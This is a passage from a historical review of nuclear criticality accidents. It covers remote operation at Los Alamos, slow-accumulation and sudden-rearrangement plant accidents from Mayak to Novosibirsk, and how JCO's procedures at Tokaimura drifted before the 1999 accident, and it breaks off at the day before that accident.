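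In February 1951 a safety system at Los Alamos caused a criticality excursion. A team had built the apparatus in 1949 to measure a single piece of uranium under water, and its fastest safety device was an air-driven piston that pulled the piece up and out. This is sensible with one piece, because it takes the metal away from the water that reflects its neutrons. Later the team added a second support to find out how close two pieces could come before they went critical. Their last measurement, with a solid cylinder of 24.4 kg close to a hollow one of 38.5 kg, put the pair about 2.2 dollars of reactivity below critical. When they triggered the shutdown, the rush of water added reactivity, and so did lifting the solid cylinder, which had been sitting slightly lower than the other and now came level with it. Together these effects added more than three dollars. The team had measured how far the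 cylinders were from critical only at rest.

In February 1956, an Oak Ridge team was working with a small but well-measured margin below critical. Their shallow tank was 0.76 metres across and held 58.9 litres of uranium solution. Before the last addition they were about 100 millilitres short of critical, a layer about 0.2 millimetres thick in a tank that wide. They meant to go slightly above critical and measure how fast the power rose. They added solution, and the power began to rise slowly. The operator then turned the switch to drain, but the air that pushed solution into the tank had not yet escaped from the storage vessel, and solution apparently kept flowing in for several seconds. The power rose faster, and both the crew and the instruments triggered the emergency shutdown, which dropped a cadmium sheet into the tank.

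The sheet should have stopped the reaction, but its lower edge was slightly bent. McLaughlin and colleagues think the sheet set off a wave that converged somewhere in the tank and deepened the liquid there. With only a millimetre of depth between critical and prompt critical, a small wave was enough, and they estimate it took the solution about two dollars past prompt critical. The burst of 1.6 × 10¹⁷ fissions threw a good deal of the solution out of the tank, but the largest dose anyone received was 0.6 rem.

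An accurate measurement can also mislead a crew if the parts are not where the crew thinks they are. At Livermore, California, in March 1963, a crew was raising a uranium cylinder in steps into a set of uranium rings surrounded by a beryllium reflector. They measured the multiplication seven times without trouble. The eighth assembly also looked normal, but then the system suddenly went far past critical. The cylinder was probably very slightly off centre and had lifted one or more of the rings, which then slid back into place. About 15 kg of uranium burned and 10 kg melted. The assembly was in a heavily shielded vault with the crew outside, and no one received more than 0.12 rem.

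In May 1971, a crew at the Kurchatov Institute followed the 1/M procedure properly, adding a few fuel rods at a time under water until 1,790 closely packed rods went critical. They inserted the control rods and removed the neutron source, and four people went in to look at the core with no shield to protect them. The supervisor then ordered the tank drained through the emergency valve, which took 20 to 30 seconds, instead of the slow valve used after earlier runs, which took 15 to 20 minutes. The plastic plate carrying the rods nearly filled the tank, and it sagged as the water rushed out beneath it. The rods fell out of their upper grid and fanned apart to a wider spacing, at which a few hundred would have been enough to go critical. A technician received about 6,000 rem and the supervisor 2,000, and both died. Two others survived doses of 700 to 800 rem with lasting health damage.

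### Working from a distance

After Slotin's accident, Los Alamos stopped assembling critical systems by hand. Crews ran the machines by remote control from a quarter of a mile (400 metres) away and watched them on television. Hugh Paxton, one of the experimenters, recalls in his foreword to the review that the operator cried out "a disaster!" at the first burst there. He adds that neither that burst nor the later ones hurt anyone.

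The table leaves out the 1949 accident in the laboratory's small research reactor, whose operator received 2.5 rad.

| Los Alamos accident | Fissions | Position of the crew | Worst dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | 10¹⁶ | At the assembly | 510 rem, fatal |
| May 1946 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | At the assembly | 2,100 rem, fatal |
| February 1951 | 10¹⁷ | Remote | None |
| April 1952 | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | Remote | None |
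| February 1954 | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ | Remote | None |
| July 1956 | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | Remote | None |
| February 1957 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | Remote | Not significant |
| June 1960 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | Remote | Too small to measure |
| December 1962 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | Remote | Too small to measure |

Los Alamos had seven more excursions after crews began working from a distance, and each released more fissions than Daghlian's or Slotin's. The one in 1957 released forty times as many as Slotin's and warped and oxidized the uranium. Crews kept making the kinds of errors that had killed people, but the distance protected them and nobody died. This is the clearest success in the history of these experiments, and it did not depend on anyone getting better at judging how close an assembly was to criticality.

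It worked only while people stayed away. Twelve people died in the reactor and critical-experiment accidents in the review. Ten of them died after 1946, and all ten had been next to the assembly.

| Place and year | What the victims were doing | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Vinca, 1958 | Running an unshielded experiment from the same room | 1 |
| Idaho, 1961 | Reconnecting control rods on a reactor that was shut down | 3 |
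| Chelyabinsk-70, 1968 | Lowering a reflector with a hoist | 2 |
| Kurchatov Institute, 1971 | Looking at the core after an experiment | 2 |
| Buenos Aires, 1983 | Changing fuel without draining the tank | 1 |
| Sarov, 1997 | Building an assembly by hand | 1 |

The three in Idaho died in a steam explosion that followed the burst, and the others died of radiation. Except at Vinca, the victims were preparing an assembly, changing it or clearing up. This work brought them close to the assembly and was easy to think of as separate from the experiment.

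A 1/M plot can show how far one arrangement is from critical, in the best cases to within a fraction of a millimetre of solution. If someone moves the vessel, drains it faster or adds a part, the measurement no longer applies. Under the rules at Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian weapons laboratory in the Urals, "every unmeasured system is assumed to be critical."

On a Friday in April 1968, two of the laboratory's specialists measured a uranium shell with a thick uranium reflector and an empty space in the middle. They had theatre tickets for that evening but stayed to repeat the experiment with a polyethylene ball in the space, which the senior man expected to make little difference. They had left the lower half of the reflector 90 millimetres above its stop instead of 20, too close to the core. They had also not switched the instrument that would have warned of rising neutron multiplication back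 on after the daytime run. The machine couldn't lower the upper half by remote control, so the senior man lowered it with a hoist while his younger colleague guided it with both hands. The assembly went past prompt critical just before the two halves closed. The younger man died after three days and the older after 54.

In June 1997 an experienced experimenter at Sarov, working alone, began rebuilding an assembly that had performed safely in 1972. He copied its dimensions from the old logbook but wrote the copper reflector's outer dimension as 265 millimetres instead of 205. The extra copper sent more neutrons back into the uranium. As he was placing the first of the upper copper shells, it dropped onto the lower half, and he saw a flash. He left the room, closed the shielding door and reported what had happened. He died within three days. The assembly kept reacting for six and a half days,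 until a crew lifted most of it off its stand with a remotely controlled vacuum gripper.

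## Plant accident reports: what changed while nothing seemed to happen

Nobody plots 1/M for an ordinary tank in a process plant. Operators rely on mass limits, narrow vessels and written procedures. If the tank's contents change, someone has to notice from a sample, a weighing, a label or a look inside.

McLaughlin and colleagues describe how plants missed the changes that led to accidents. In a slow accumulation, uranium or plutonium builds up a little at a time over many similar operations, raising k until an ordinary operation takes it past 1. This happened at Mayak in 1957, Windscale in 1970, Idaho in 1978 and Novosibirsk in 1997. In a sudden rearrangement, a single act brings material together or changes its shape, and k jumps within seconds, as at Los Alamos in 1958 and Wood River Junction in 1964. For all six accidents, it is worth asking how long the work had gone safely, which quantity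 was moving towards the threshold, who could have seen it move, and what finally took it past.

### Mayak, April 1957: a crust under the filter

Workers at Mayak were recovering highly enriched uranium from liquid waste in small batches. They mixed uranium solution with oxalic acid in a heated, stirred vessel to turn the uranium into a solid. A vacuum then pulled the liquid through a cloth filter into a receiving vessel below. Each batch was limited to 800 g of uranium. McLaughlin and colleagues write that this limit had kept the amounts under fairly accurate control in the past, but they don't say for how many years or batches.

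The receiving vessel was a horizontal cylinder 450 mm across, too wide for its shape to prevent a chain reaction, so safety depended on the filtered liquid containing very little uranium. But hot or acidic liquid keeps more uranium dissolved, and the operators controlled the temperature only by timing the heating, usually for about ten minutes. When the liquid cooled in the receiving vessel, more uranium came out of solution and hardened into a thin crust on the lower walls. Small flaws in the filter cloth may also have let some solid through.

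Until early 1957 workers cleaned the vessels mechanically. This contaminated the workers and held up production, so two months before the accident the plant switched to flushing the vessels with acid. The review lists the switch as a likely major contributor to the accident.

After each batch, operators compared the uranium that had gone in with the uranium that had come out, and they could load the next batch if the difference was under 5%. This check could have caught the buildup, but nobody added up the losses from one batch to the next. The vessel eventually held about 3.4 kg of uranium, including 3.06 kg of uranium-235. If each 800 g batch lost 40 g, or 5%, that much could have built up in about 85 batches without anyone breaking a rule.

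Radiation staff also routinely checked the glovebox for uranium by holding portable gamma-ray instruments against the outside, although no criticality rule required this. They reported no rise, possibly because highly enriched uranium gives off mostly weak gamma rays, and steel and the uranium itself absorb many of them. Looking inside the vessel would have shown whether uranium was building up, but there was no convenient way to do it.

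On 21 April an operator was filtering what seemed to be an ordinary batch when the filter cloth bulged upwards and gas burst out, throwing some of the solid onto the glovebox floor. He gathered it up by hand, put it back, and felt ill within seconds. The building had no criticality alarm and the operators had no criticality training, so the people in the room could not explain what they had seen. About 15 to 20 minutes later a radiation controller measured intense gamma rays from the receiving vessel and ordered everyone out. The operator had received about 3,000 rad and died twelve days later. Five others received 300 rad or more and recovered.

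The review identifies nothing unusual about the last batch. The plant put the glovebox back together with essentially the same equipment, added a radiation meter, revised the instructions and restarted within days.

### Windscale, August 1970: solvent that could not drain

The Windscale plant, in north-west England, recovered plutonium from scrap. Its operators dissolved about 300 g of plutonium at a time and adjusted the solution to between 6 and 7 g per litre, too dilute to become critical in any quantity. The 300 g was also about half the smallest mass that can become critical at any dilution. A vacuum lifted each 50-litre batch into a transfer vessel, and from there it drained through a U-shaped pipe to the next stage. The pipe dipped 7.6 metres so that contamination could not flow back.

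At some point an oily solvent, tributyl phosphate in kerosene, got into the transfer vessel and floated on the denser plutonium solution. A 7.6-metre column of solution on one side of the U could balance 10.3 metres of solvent on the other, so each batch drained out from under the solvent, which stayed in the vessel. Investigators found that the solvent had partly broken down and concluded that it had been there for several months, perhaps two years, during which the transfers went on without incident.

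The plant used this kind of solvent because it draws plutonium out of water-based solutions, and the trapped solvent drew plutonium from every batch that passed beneath it. By August 1970 the trapped solvent amounted to 39 litres and held 55 g of plutonium per litre, or 2.15 kg in all, about seven times as much as a batch contained. The amount of plutonium probably did not rise steadily, because the plant occasionally flushed the system with nitric acid, which would have removed some of it.

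Every batch was as dilute as it should have been, so the concentrations gave no sign of the danger, but the plutonium missing from the batches might have. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that the last transfer left about 30 g in the solvent, roughly a tenth of the batch. An accurate balance of plutonium in and out of that vessel could have detected a loss of that size, although they note that in some accidents the loss was too gradual for the accounting methods of the time. After the accident, staff had to cut a 150 mm hole in the concrete roof and develop a fibre-optic viewer before they could see that the vessel contained liquid. Until then they had feared that it held tens of kilograms of solid plutonium.

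Investigators worked out what had made the vessel go critical by building a copy in transparent plastic and watching a transfer. While a batch is pouring in, the stream of dilute solution cuts through the middle of the solvent and lowers k. When the pouring stops, the stream disappears, but a mixed layer about 7.6 cm thick remains between the solvent and the solution for a few seconds before the liquids separate. The investigators calculated that the vessel was about 5 dollars more reactive in those few seconds than during the pour, and 10 to 15 dollars more reactive than after the liquids had separated.

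So each transfer took the vessel through a short peak in k, after which it was again far below critical. The peaks rose as the solvent grew richer in plutonium. On 24 August one peak went slightly past critical for less than ten seconds and produced about 10¹⁵ fissions. One of the two people in the plant received 2 rad and the other less than 1.

Researchers have since modelled the accident in more detail. Daniels, Williams and Eaton, in *Steady-state analysis of the 1970 Windscale nuclear criticality incident*, treat the solution, the solvent and the emulsion between them as separate materials. A companion study, *Transient analysis of the 1970 Windscale nuclear criticality incident*, simulates the burst. In its models, the emulsion's droplet size and the outlet pipe's radius made comparatively little difference to the number of fissions.

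The deep U-pipe, a safety feature, held the solvent in place. The accident was hard to understand even after everyone knew which vessel was involved, and McLaughlin and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that anyone can calculate the probability of such accidents for a particular process.

### Idaho, October 1978: water in a tank that held no uranium

The Idaho plant that recovered uranium from used reactor fuel had criticality accidents in 1959 and 1961, then none for more than seventeen years, until 1978. After the 1961 accident, according to Idaho National Laboratory, managers restricted the use of compressed air to move liquids and fitted a neutron-absorbing grid of borated steel in the part of the evaporator where the accident had happened. The 1978 accident began elsewhere, in a tank of aluminium nitrate solution that contained no uranium.

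The plant extracted uranium with a solvent in a series of tall columns. In the first column, the solvent took up uranium from the dissolved fuel and left most of the radioactive waste in the water. In the second, a solution of aluminium nitrate in water washed the rest of the waste out of the solvent. The salt was meant to keep the uranium in the solvent, so that the wash would pick up only about 0.15 g of uranium per litre. The used wash then went back to the first column.

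For about a month, a valve had been leaking water into the tank where workers made up the wash. The wash should have contained 0.75 moles of salt per litre. Below 0.5, it starts to pull uranium out of the solvent, and it pulls out more as it gets weaker.

| Date in 1978 | Aluminium nitrate in the wash (moles per litre) |
|---|---|
| Specified strength | 0.75 |
| 15 September | 0.7 |
| 27 September | 0.47 |
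| 18 October, the day after the accident | 0.084 |

The wash carried the uranium back to the first column, where the solvent took it up again and returned it to the second. Uranium built up in the second column as this cycle repeated and fresh uranium kept arriving.

Several people could have seen that the wash was too weak. The make-up tank's density alarm was out of order, and nobody had installed the one that the drawings showed on the tank that fed the column. The make-up tank's level recorder had run out of paper on 29 September. More wash came out of the make-up tank than workers had put in, and no one noticed. The procedure called for a sample before each transfer between the tanks, but the copy on the plant floor was an old version without that step. The operators' average experience had also fallen sharply in the previous two years.

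The clearest warning was the sample from 27 September, twenty days before the accident, which was already below 0.5. McLaughlin and colleagues don't say when it was analysed.

On the evening of 17 October, workers refilled the feed tank with the weakest wash so far. About an hour and a half later, the operator had trouble controlling the second column and lowered the pressure, which increased the flow of uranium-bearing wash. According to the records, the reaction grew very slowly and then sharply. At about 20:40 a monitor on the plant's chimney sounded, and by 21:06 everyone was out. The operator had shut off the feeds but left the column's perforated plates pulsing up and down, and their mixing probably ended the reaction. It had produced 2.7 × 10¹⁸ fissions. The column was behind shielding and nobody received a significant dose, but the plant had a long and expensive shutdown.

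### Novosibirsk, May 1997: thirteen years of the same process

By 1997 the Novosibirsk plant had been etching fuel rods to a fixed standard for 13 years. Staff controlled the number of rods per batch, the strength of the chemicals, the temperature and the time in each bath. At up to 300 transfers a year, they may have pumped used solution into or out of the two receiver vessels nearly 3,900 times.

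The controlled quantities were not moving towards the threshold, but three others were. Etching removes a little uranium dioxide from the surface of the rods, and some of it settled in the receiver vessels as a crust with loose particles above it. The vessel walls were bulging, for reasons the investigators never established. The plant had also changed its uranium fuel from 36% to 90% enrichment.

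McLaughlin and colleagues date the change in enrichment to around 1986 in one passage and to about 1984, 13 years before the accident, in another. The receiver vessels were approved for a maximum of 36%, and the plant did not consult the regulator about the change. Staff later recovered 24.4 kg of uranium from the vessels, with an average enrichment of 70%. If the deposit contained only the grades used before and after the change, more than a third of it was the earlier grade. It contained about 17 kg of uranium-235, compared with about 9 kg if it had all been 36% enriched.

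The 24.4 kg was spread over 3,900 transfers, or about 6 g per transfer. The plant did its annual uranium inventory for the building as a whole, and a loss that small did not show. The plant also did not measure the uranium in the used solution. The building had no equipment for this because the drawings showed favourable geometry for everything downstream of the baths.

In 1996 staff came close to finding the problem. They opened the vessel that collected solution before the pump and found a solid deposit of 5.5 kg, more than two-thirds of it uranium. Some of the uranium was only 36% enriched, so the deposit had been growing for over ten years. They dissolved it with nitric acid. The solution collected in that vessel went on to the receiver vessels, but nobody looked there, mainly because the safety limits for those vessels did not require monitoring.

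The transfer on the morning of 15 May 1997 seems to have been like the others, and the alarm sounded afterward, as the particles settled.

After stopping the reaction, the staff sampled the well-stirred liquid. It had 6 g of uranium per litre, which suggested 7.8 kg in the two vessels together, less than a third of the actual amount. Most of the uranium was in the crust. When they filtered the liquid, only 0.3 g per litre passed through, so a routine sample of clear solution would have shown almost no uranium. The plant replaced the vessels and began checking regularly for uranium deposits and for changes in the vessels' shape.

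### Los Alamos, December 1958: a tank that was safe until someone stirred it

In each accident that involved slow accumulation, a change had been present in the equipment for at least a month beforehand. At Los Alamos, the dangerous mixture may have existed for only hours or days.

The operation there recovered plutonium from slag, broken crucibles and other leftovers, and its solutions normally contained less than 0.1 g of plutonium per litre. Workers handled them in large tanks under written rules that had worked for more than seven years. The laboratory's criticality safety committee reviewed the whole plutonium area about a month before the accident. The laboratory was already planning to replace the large tanks with a bank of narrow pipes, and accepted the existing rules for the six to eight months the replacement would take.

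At the end of December the staff interrupted the normal flow of liquids to take the annual inventory of the plutonium in each vessel. Two of the vessels contained unexpected solids rich in plutonium, which should have gone through a separate process. Someone washed the solids into a large vessel that held dilute solutions. Workers then drew off most of the watery liquid and sent the remaining 200 litres, which included nitric acid, to a 1,000-litre tank that already contained 295 litres of an emulsion of oil and water. The acid probably broke the emulsion into the two layers that the stirrer later disturbed, and the upper layer held nearly all the plutonium.

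The amount of plutonium in one tank changed because of the inventory. Someone who sampled the solids before washing them out would have found the plutonium. After the accident, the laboratory improved its methods for sampling solids. A neutron counter beside the tank might also have detected the change, since k was already about 0.99. The operator at the sight glass had no reason to suspect anything, and switching on the stirrer was routine.

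The laboratory installed the narrow pipes before restarting, about six weeks later.

### Wood River Junction, July 1964: the wrong bottle

The United Nuclear plant at Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, recovered highly enriched uranium from scrap left over from making fuel. The plant had been running for 131 days when the accident happened, and the method that led to it had been in use for eight days.

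In the final stage of purification the plant passed its uranium solution through trichloroethane, a solvent. The designers expected each charge of solvent to last six months to a year, but it lasted about a week. Workers therefore had to recover the traces of uranium from the spent solvent before throwing it away, by shaking it with sodium carbonate in 11-litre bottles. The bottles were 127 mm across, narrow enough to be safe with almost any contents. This was laborious, and by 16 July a lot of spent solvent had piled up. A supervisor then let an operator use a stirred tank 457 mm across instead, as long as the solvent contained no more than 800 parts of uranium per million. Two operators then washed 10 to 12 bottles each in the tank without trouble.

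The safety of the new method depended entirely on what was in the bottle. A bottle of spent solvent contained about 10 g of uranium. But on 23 July an evaporator broke down, and while cleaning it workers found a plug of uranium nitrate crystals in a pipe. They dissolved the plug with steam and drained the liquid into the same kind of bottle. The liquid contained 256 g of uranium per litre, or about 2.8 kg in a full bottle.

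All the bottles of concentrated solution had correct labels. On the evening of 24 July the operator asked his supervisor, who said there was no need, whether he should wash some solvent. He went to fetch a bottle anyway, perhaps only because he wanted an empty one, and took a concentrated one by mistake. Investigators found its label on the floor near the cart he had used. He carried the bottle to the third floor and poured it into the tank, which already held 41 litres of sodium carbonate solution. The tank went critical when nearly all the uranium was in. The operator received about 10,000 rad and died 49 hours later.

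An hour and a half after the Wood River Junction accident, the plant superintendent went in to make the tank safe and switched off the stirrer. The whirlpool in the tank flattened out, and the liquid's new shape set off a second burst, or several small ones, just after he left the room. Nobody realized this until the dose estimates came back, with about 60 rad for the superintendent and 100 for the supervisor who had waited at the door. A stirrer had also been involved at Los Alamos, where switching it on started the reaction.

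The operator was best placed to see the danger, by reading the label. Others could have seen that the safeguard was weak. The supervisor who approved the tank had given up the protection of the narrow bottles without adding another physical safeguard. The plant's licence did not cover washing the solvent by any method, so the regulator had never examined it, and no inspector had visited the plant since it opened. *Nuclear Incident at United Nuclear Corporation, Wood River Junction, Rhode Island* (Allison, Shapiro and colleagues, 1964), which the company's own investigators finished four weeks after the accident, has separate sections on the labelling of the bottles and the washing of the solvent.

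### Did long safe operation come first?

Two more accidents help to test whether a long safe record is typical. Both were sudden rearrangements.

In March 1953, workers at Mayak were storing plutonium solution in two rows of identical vessels with a limit of 500 g of plutonium each. Their log showed three vessels above the limit, and two in use that were supposed to stay empty. To make room for a delivery, two operators used a vacuum hose to move 26 litres of solution into a vessel that the log listed as empty. It already held 5 litres that nobody had recorded. The operators had planned for 624 g, which was already over the limit, and ended up with about 840 g.

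In December 1978, an operator at the Siberian Chemical Combine in Tomsk was moving plutonium ingots between gloveboxes in lined containers. Each container at his workstation was supposed to hold one ingot. Under pressure to finish, he asked a colleague to help, which the rules forbade. The colleague put an ingot into a container that already held one, and the operator later added a third without checking. As he placed a fourth, bringing the total to 10.68 kg, he saw a flash and felt heat on his hands. He survived but lost both arms up to the elbows. The container could hold more than a critical mass, and the plant had assumed that trained staff would never exceed twice a limit.

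| Accident | Kind | Safe operation before it | What was changing | Who could have seen it | What tipped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak 1953 | Sudden | Under a year with these vessels | Plutonium in one storage vessel | Shift staff, by checking the vessel against the log | Adding 26 litres to a vessel that was not empty |
| Mayak 1957 | Slow | Not stated; the cleaning method was two months old | Uranium crust in the receiving vessel | Operators, by adding up the losses | An ordinary batch |
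| Los Alamos 1958 | Sudden | More than 7 years under the same rules | Plutonium in one tank | Inventory staff, by sampling the solids | Switching on a stirrer |
| Wood River Junction 1964 | Sudden | 131 days for the plant, 8 for the method | Uranium in the bottles | The operator, by reading the label | Pouring one bottle |
| Windscale 1970 | Slow | Months, perhaps two years, with the solvent in place | Plutonium in trapped solvent | Plutonium accountants, from what each batch lost | The end of an ordinary transfer |
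| Idaho 1978 | Slow | Over 17 years since the plant's last criticality accident | Strength of the wash, then uranium in the column | Operators and laboratory, from density and samples | Weaker wash and a change in pressure |
| Tomsk 1978 | Sudden | 15 years since the site's last; not stated for the glovebox | Ingots in one container | Either operator, by looking inside | Adding a fourth ingot |
| Novosibirsk 1997 | Slow | 13 years of the same process | Deposit, enrichment and vessel thickness | Staff who found a similar deposit in 1996 | Particles settling after an ordinary transfer |

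Long safe operation clearly preceded the accidents at Novosibirsk and Los Alamos. It also preceded the one at Idaho, if the record of the whole plant counts, and probably the one at Windscale, where the hazard itself was months old. It did not precede the accidents at Wood River Junction or at Mayak in 1953. The work at Mayak in 1957 and Tomsk in 1978 was routine, but its history is missing from the record.

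Other plant accidents happened during new or unusual work. The Mayak crew of January 1958 was using a larger vessel for the first time, and the building at Tokaimura ran only occasionally, for special orders. McLaughlin and colleagues say that many plant accidents happened during non-routine operations, but that there were too few accidents to support a strong conclusion. An accident after years of safe work is therefore a common pattern, but not a rule.

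Where the pattern does hold, years without an accident are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. With the figures from Mayak in 1957, a vessel that becomes critical with 3,400 g of uranium, and in which each batch leaves 40 g behind, would run safely for 84 batches and become critical on the 85th. Its record would be clean after 20 batches, with the vessel about a quarter of the way to the threshold, and just as clean after 80, with the vessel 94% of the way there. Each batch changes the system, so a safe batch is not another test of the same one, and the number of safe batches measures how much uranium has collected.

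The Los Alamos accident needs a different explanation, because the earlier work there had not brought the tank any closer to critical. Seven safe years with solutions below 0.1 g per litre are good evidence that such solutions were safe in those tanks, but they are not evidence about a tank with 3 kg of plutonium, which the workers had presumably never had.

The two kinds of accident also leave different amounts of time for a check to work. The crust at Mayak had probably been growing faster for two months, the wash at Idaho had been getting weaker for about a month, and the deposits at Novosibirsk had been there for over ten years. One good measurement at almost any point late in those periods would have been enough. The concentrated bottles at Wood River Junction were a day old, and the extra ingots at Tomsk had been in the container for part of one shift, so an occasional inspection would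 almost certainly have missed them. A tank too narrow to go critical would have prevented the accident at Wood River Junction, and a container too small for a second ingot would have prevented the one at Tomsk, even if nobody had noticed a problem.

### What accident reports cannot show

These accounts all start from an accident and work backwards. Investigators who know which vessel went critical can find the leaking valve, the missing step in the procedure and the change in cleaning, and put them in order. The people in the plant saw the same facts among many others that led to no accident.

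Hindsight also makes it hard to tell which of the listed failures mattered. The level recorder at Idaho was empty, but the leak was so slow that even a working recorder would have shown it only to someone who studied several days of chart. The broken density alarm is more likely to have mattered, since a working one would have signalled the dilution directly. McLaughlin and colleagues found that every plant accident had more than one cause. This could mean that an accident needs several failures at once, or that any plant has several failures at any given time and people write them down only after an accident.

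Choosing between those readings would take information about plants that had no accident. Suppose that 200 vessels around the world had a crust like the one at Mayak and only one of them went critical. The crust would then be a weak warning. If the Mayak vessel was the only one that ever had a crust, it would be a strong warning. The accident report would read the same in both cases, and more accident reports wouldn't settle the question. One good example is enough to prove that a margin can shrink while a plant's record stays clean, but accident reports can't show how often margins shrink, or how often they shrink without an accident.

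The reports are also incomplete about the accidents themselves. The investigators of the 1953 accident never found out who put the extra 5 litres in the vessel, or when. McLaughlin and colleagues write that the record seldom includes what operators were thinking, and they call their list of lessons "necessarily subjective" for that reason.

Some excursions may never have been recorded. In 1953, two operators at Mayak saw the solution foam and felt that the vessel was hot, but they diluted the liquid and went on with their shift without telling anyone. The accident came to light because one of them fell ill two days later. In July 1961, a small burst in a vacuum pump at Tomsk set off a radiation alarm but not the criticality alarm. A radiation officer could not find the source and let work resume. The burst was discovered only because a larger one followed when an operator switched on the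 pump less than three hours later.

The cases include a few examples of drift that did no harm. At Novosibirsk, the same solution left deposits in the collection vessel and the receiver vessels for more than ten years. The collection vessel was only 130 mm across and never went critical, and the staff cleaned it out in 1996. The review includes it because the receiver vessels went critical in 1997.

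## Tokaimura 1999: how an approved procedure drifted to an accident

The Tokaimura accident came from changes to the procedure, not from an unseen buildup like the one at Windscale, where plutonium collected in a vessel while operators repeated the same transfer. Over about seven years, the company changed how its workers made a product that stayed much the same from one campaign to the next. The last change, made the day before the accident, set off the burst that killed two workers.

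The fullest account is the final report of Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, *ウラン加工工場臨界事故調査委員会報告* (1999). It draws on operating records, company documents and interviews collected by the Science and Technology Agency, which regulated the plant. Other investigators and critics disagree with it, and with each other, about several dates and who approved what.

### The licensed process

JCO, a subsidiary of Sumitomo Metal Mining, mostly converted uranium for ordinary power reactors. It had two large production lines for uranium enriched to 5% or less, with a combined capacity of 715 tonnes a year. The accident happened in a third, smaller building with a capacity of 3 tonnes a year. In June 1984 the government allowed JCO to handle uranium enriched to just under 20% there, and to sell it as a solution as well as a powder. The customer, a state corporation called PNC, needed the solution to make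 fuel for the experimental reactor Joyo.

Under the licence, a worker weighed out one batch of uranium oxide powder, dissolved it in nitric acid in a narrow vessel, and purified the solution in narrow extraction columns. Ammonia then turned the uranium into a solid in a precipitation tank, and a furnace turned the solid back into oxide. To fill an order for solution, workers dissolved this purified oxide again.

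A batch could contain at most 2.4 kg of uranium. JCO took this limit from a 1961 American safety guide, which put the smallest critical mass of such uranium at about 5.5 kg and divided it by a safety factor of 2.3. The guide's limits for favourable geometry were 175 mm for the diameter of a cylinder or 69 mm for the thickness of a layer.

The dissolving vessel, the extraction columns and a storage column all met the width limit, but the precipitation tank did not. It was 450 mm across and held about 100 litres, because the quality of the powder depended on how the crystals grew and how well the liquid was stirred. Its safety therefore depended on the workers keeping to the mass limit.

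The tank had one physical safeguard, its limited volume. In normal use the solution entering it contained about 45 g of uranium per litre, so a batch took up 53 litres and a second would not fit. But the solution that JCO sold to PNC contained about 370 g per litre, so a batch took up only 6.5 litres and the tank had room for fifteen batches.

Nothing in the licence suggested that this stronger solution would go into the tank. The application did not clearly describe the second dissolving, which appeared only in a handout for the expert panel that reviewed the application.

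### Thirteen years of changes

PNC's contract required JCO to deliver the solution in uniform lots of 40 litres. *Judgement on JCO Criticality Accident*, by CNIC, a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power, attributes this requirement to the time that analysis took. Transport rules required quality data on the solution, and each analysis took several days, but a uniform lot needed only one analysis.

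Each 40-litre lot contained about 14.8 kg of uranium, or slightly more than six batches. Workers could do all the other steps one batch at a time, but mixing a lot meant bringing six or seven batches together. The licence did not mention mixing, and JCO started doing it without applying for permission.

At first the crew used cross-blending. They filled ten 4-litre bottles, then divided each one equally among ten more. They kept the bottles at distances that a criticality calculation had shown to be safe, and marked the positions. Later they moved the work to other vessels. The commission's full report lists five campaigns that made solution, and the table shows how the method changed. The date of the eighth campaign is inferred from other accounts, according to which JCO had last made this fuel about three years before the accident.

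| Campaign | Where workers dissolved the powder | Where they mixed a 40-litre lot |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 1986 to 1988 | Licensed vessel | Bottles |
| Sixth, about 1993 | Licensed vessel for raw powder, 10-litre steel buckets for purified powder | Bottles |
| Seventh, fiscal 1995 | Buckets | Storage column |
| Eighth, about 1996 | Buckets | Storage column |
| Ninth, September 1999 | Buckets | Precipitation tank |

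Not counting the fifth campaign, which made no solution, the crews had used buckets for the purified powder in three earlier campaigns and the storage column for mixing in two, all without an accident. They had never used the precipitation tank for this mixing.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Shortcomings Surface at Nuclear Site*, JCO's head of manufacturing said that dissolving a batch in a bucket took 30 minutes, compared with three hours by the proper route. Using the storage column avoided the tedious work of dividing ten bottles among ten others, but it needed extra piping that the regulator had not approved.

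JCO had been breaking another rule since the fourth campaign. The licence treated dissolving, purifying and precipitating as a single operation on one batch, so workers were supposed to finish one batch before starting the next. When they finished precipitating a batch at 10:48 a.m. on 2 February 1988, they had already dissolved the next three and purified two of them.

### Who approved the changes

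The sources date the changes differently. *The Tokaï Mura Criticality Accident* (2001), an article in the French atomic energy commission's magazine *Clefs CEA*, dates the first use of buckets to 1993 and their use with raw powder to 1996. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission Following the Accident* (1999), written by three experts the agency sent to Japan two weeks after the accident, gives November 1996 for the buckets. The commission's dates come from operating records. Most likely, the IAEA was given the date when JCO rewrote its procedure, by which time crews had been using buckets for some years. An October 1997 edition of the work manual includes both the buckets and the mixing of six or seven batches in the column.

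The sources disagree more sharply about who approved the changes. The American regulator, the NRC (2000), concluded that JCO's manufacturing and quality assurance divisions approved the new procedure but its safety management division did not. According to Clefs CEA, the company's safety group approved both changes to the dissolving step.

The commission's full report describes a meeting that may explain the difference. On 8 September 1995, JCO's safety committee heard a report concluding that practice in the small building differed from the licence but caused no criticality problem. The report included an analysis of how neutrons from one bucket would affect its neighbours. The committee then produced two sets of minutes, one for internal use and one that left this item out. So people responsible for safety knew about the changes and had them analysed, whether or not their division ever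 signed the manual. Company spokesmen later told reporters that JCO had not submitted the new procedure to the regulator because it knew the regulator would refuse it.

The committee's conclusion about criticality was probably right. A bucket held 6.5 litres, or one batch, which was well below the smallest mass that could go critical, and the storage column was too narrow to go critical with any amount. But in the licensed process, uranium moved between fixed vessels through pipes. After the changes, workers carried strong solution in open containers and could pour it into anything in the room, a risk that calculations of this kind would not reveal.

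### 29 and 30 September 1999

In 1999 JCO had an order for about 160 litres of solution containing about 60 kg of uranium enriched to 18.8%. It had laid off about a third of its workforce the year before. The NRC found that two of the three workers on the job had never run this process and the third had done so for only a few months. They belonged to a crew of five that also treated liquid waste from the main production lines. They finished purifying the powder on 28 September.

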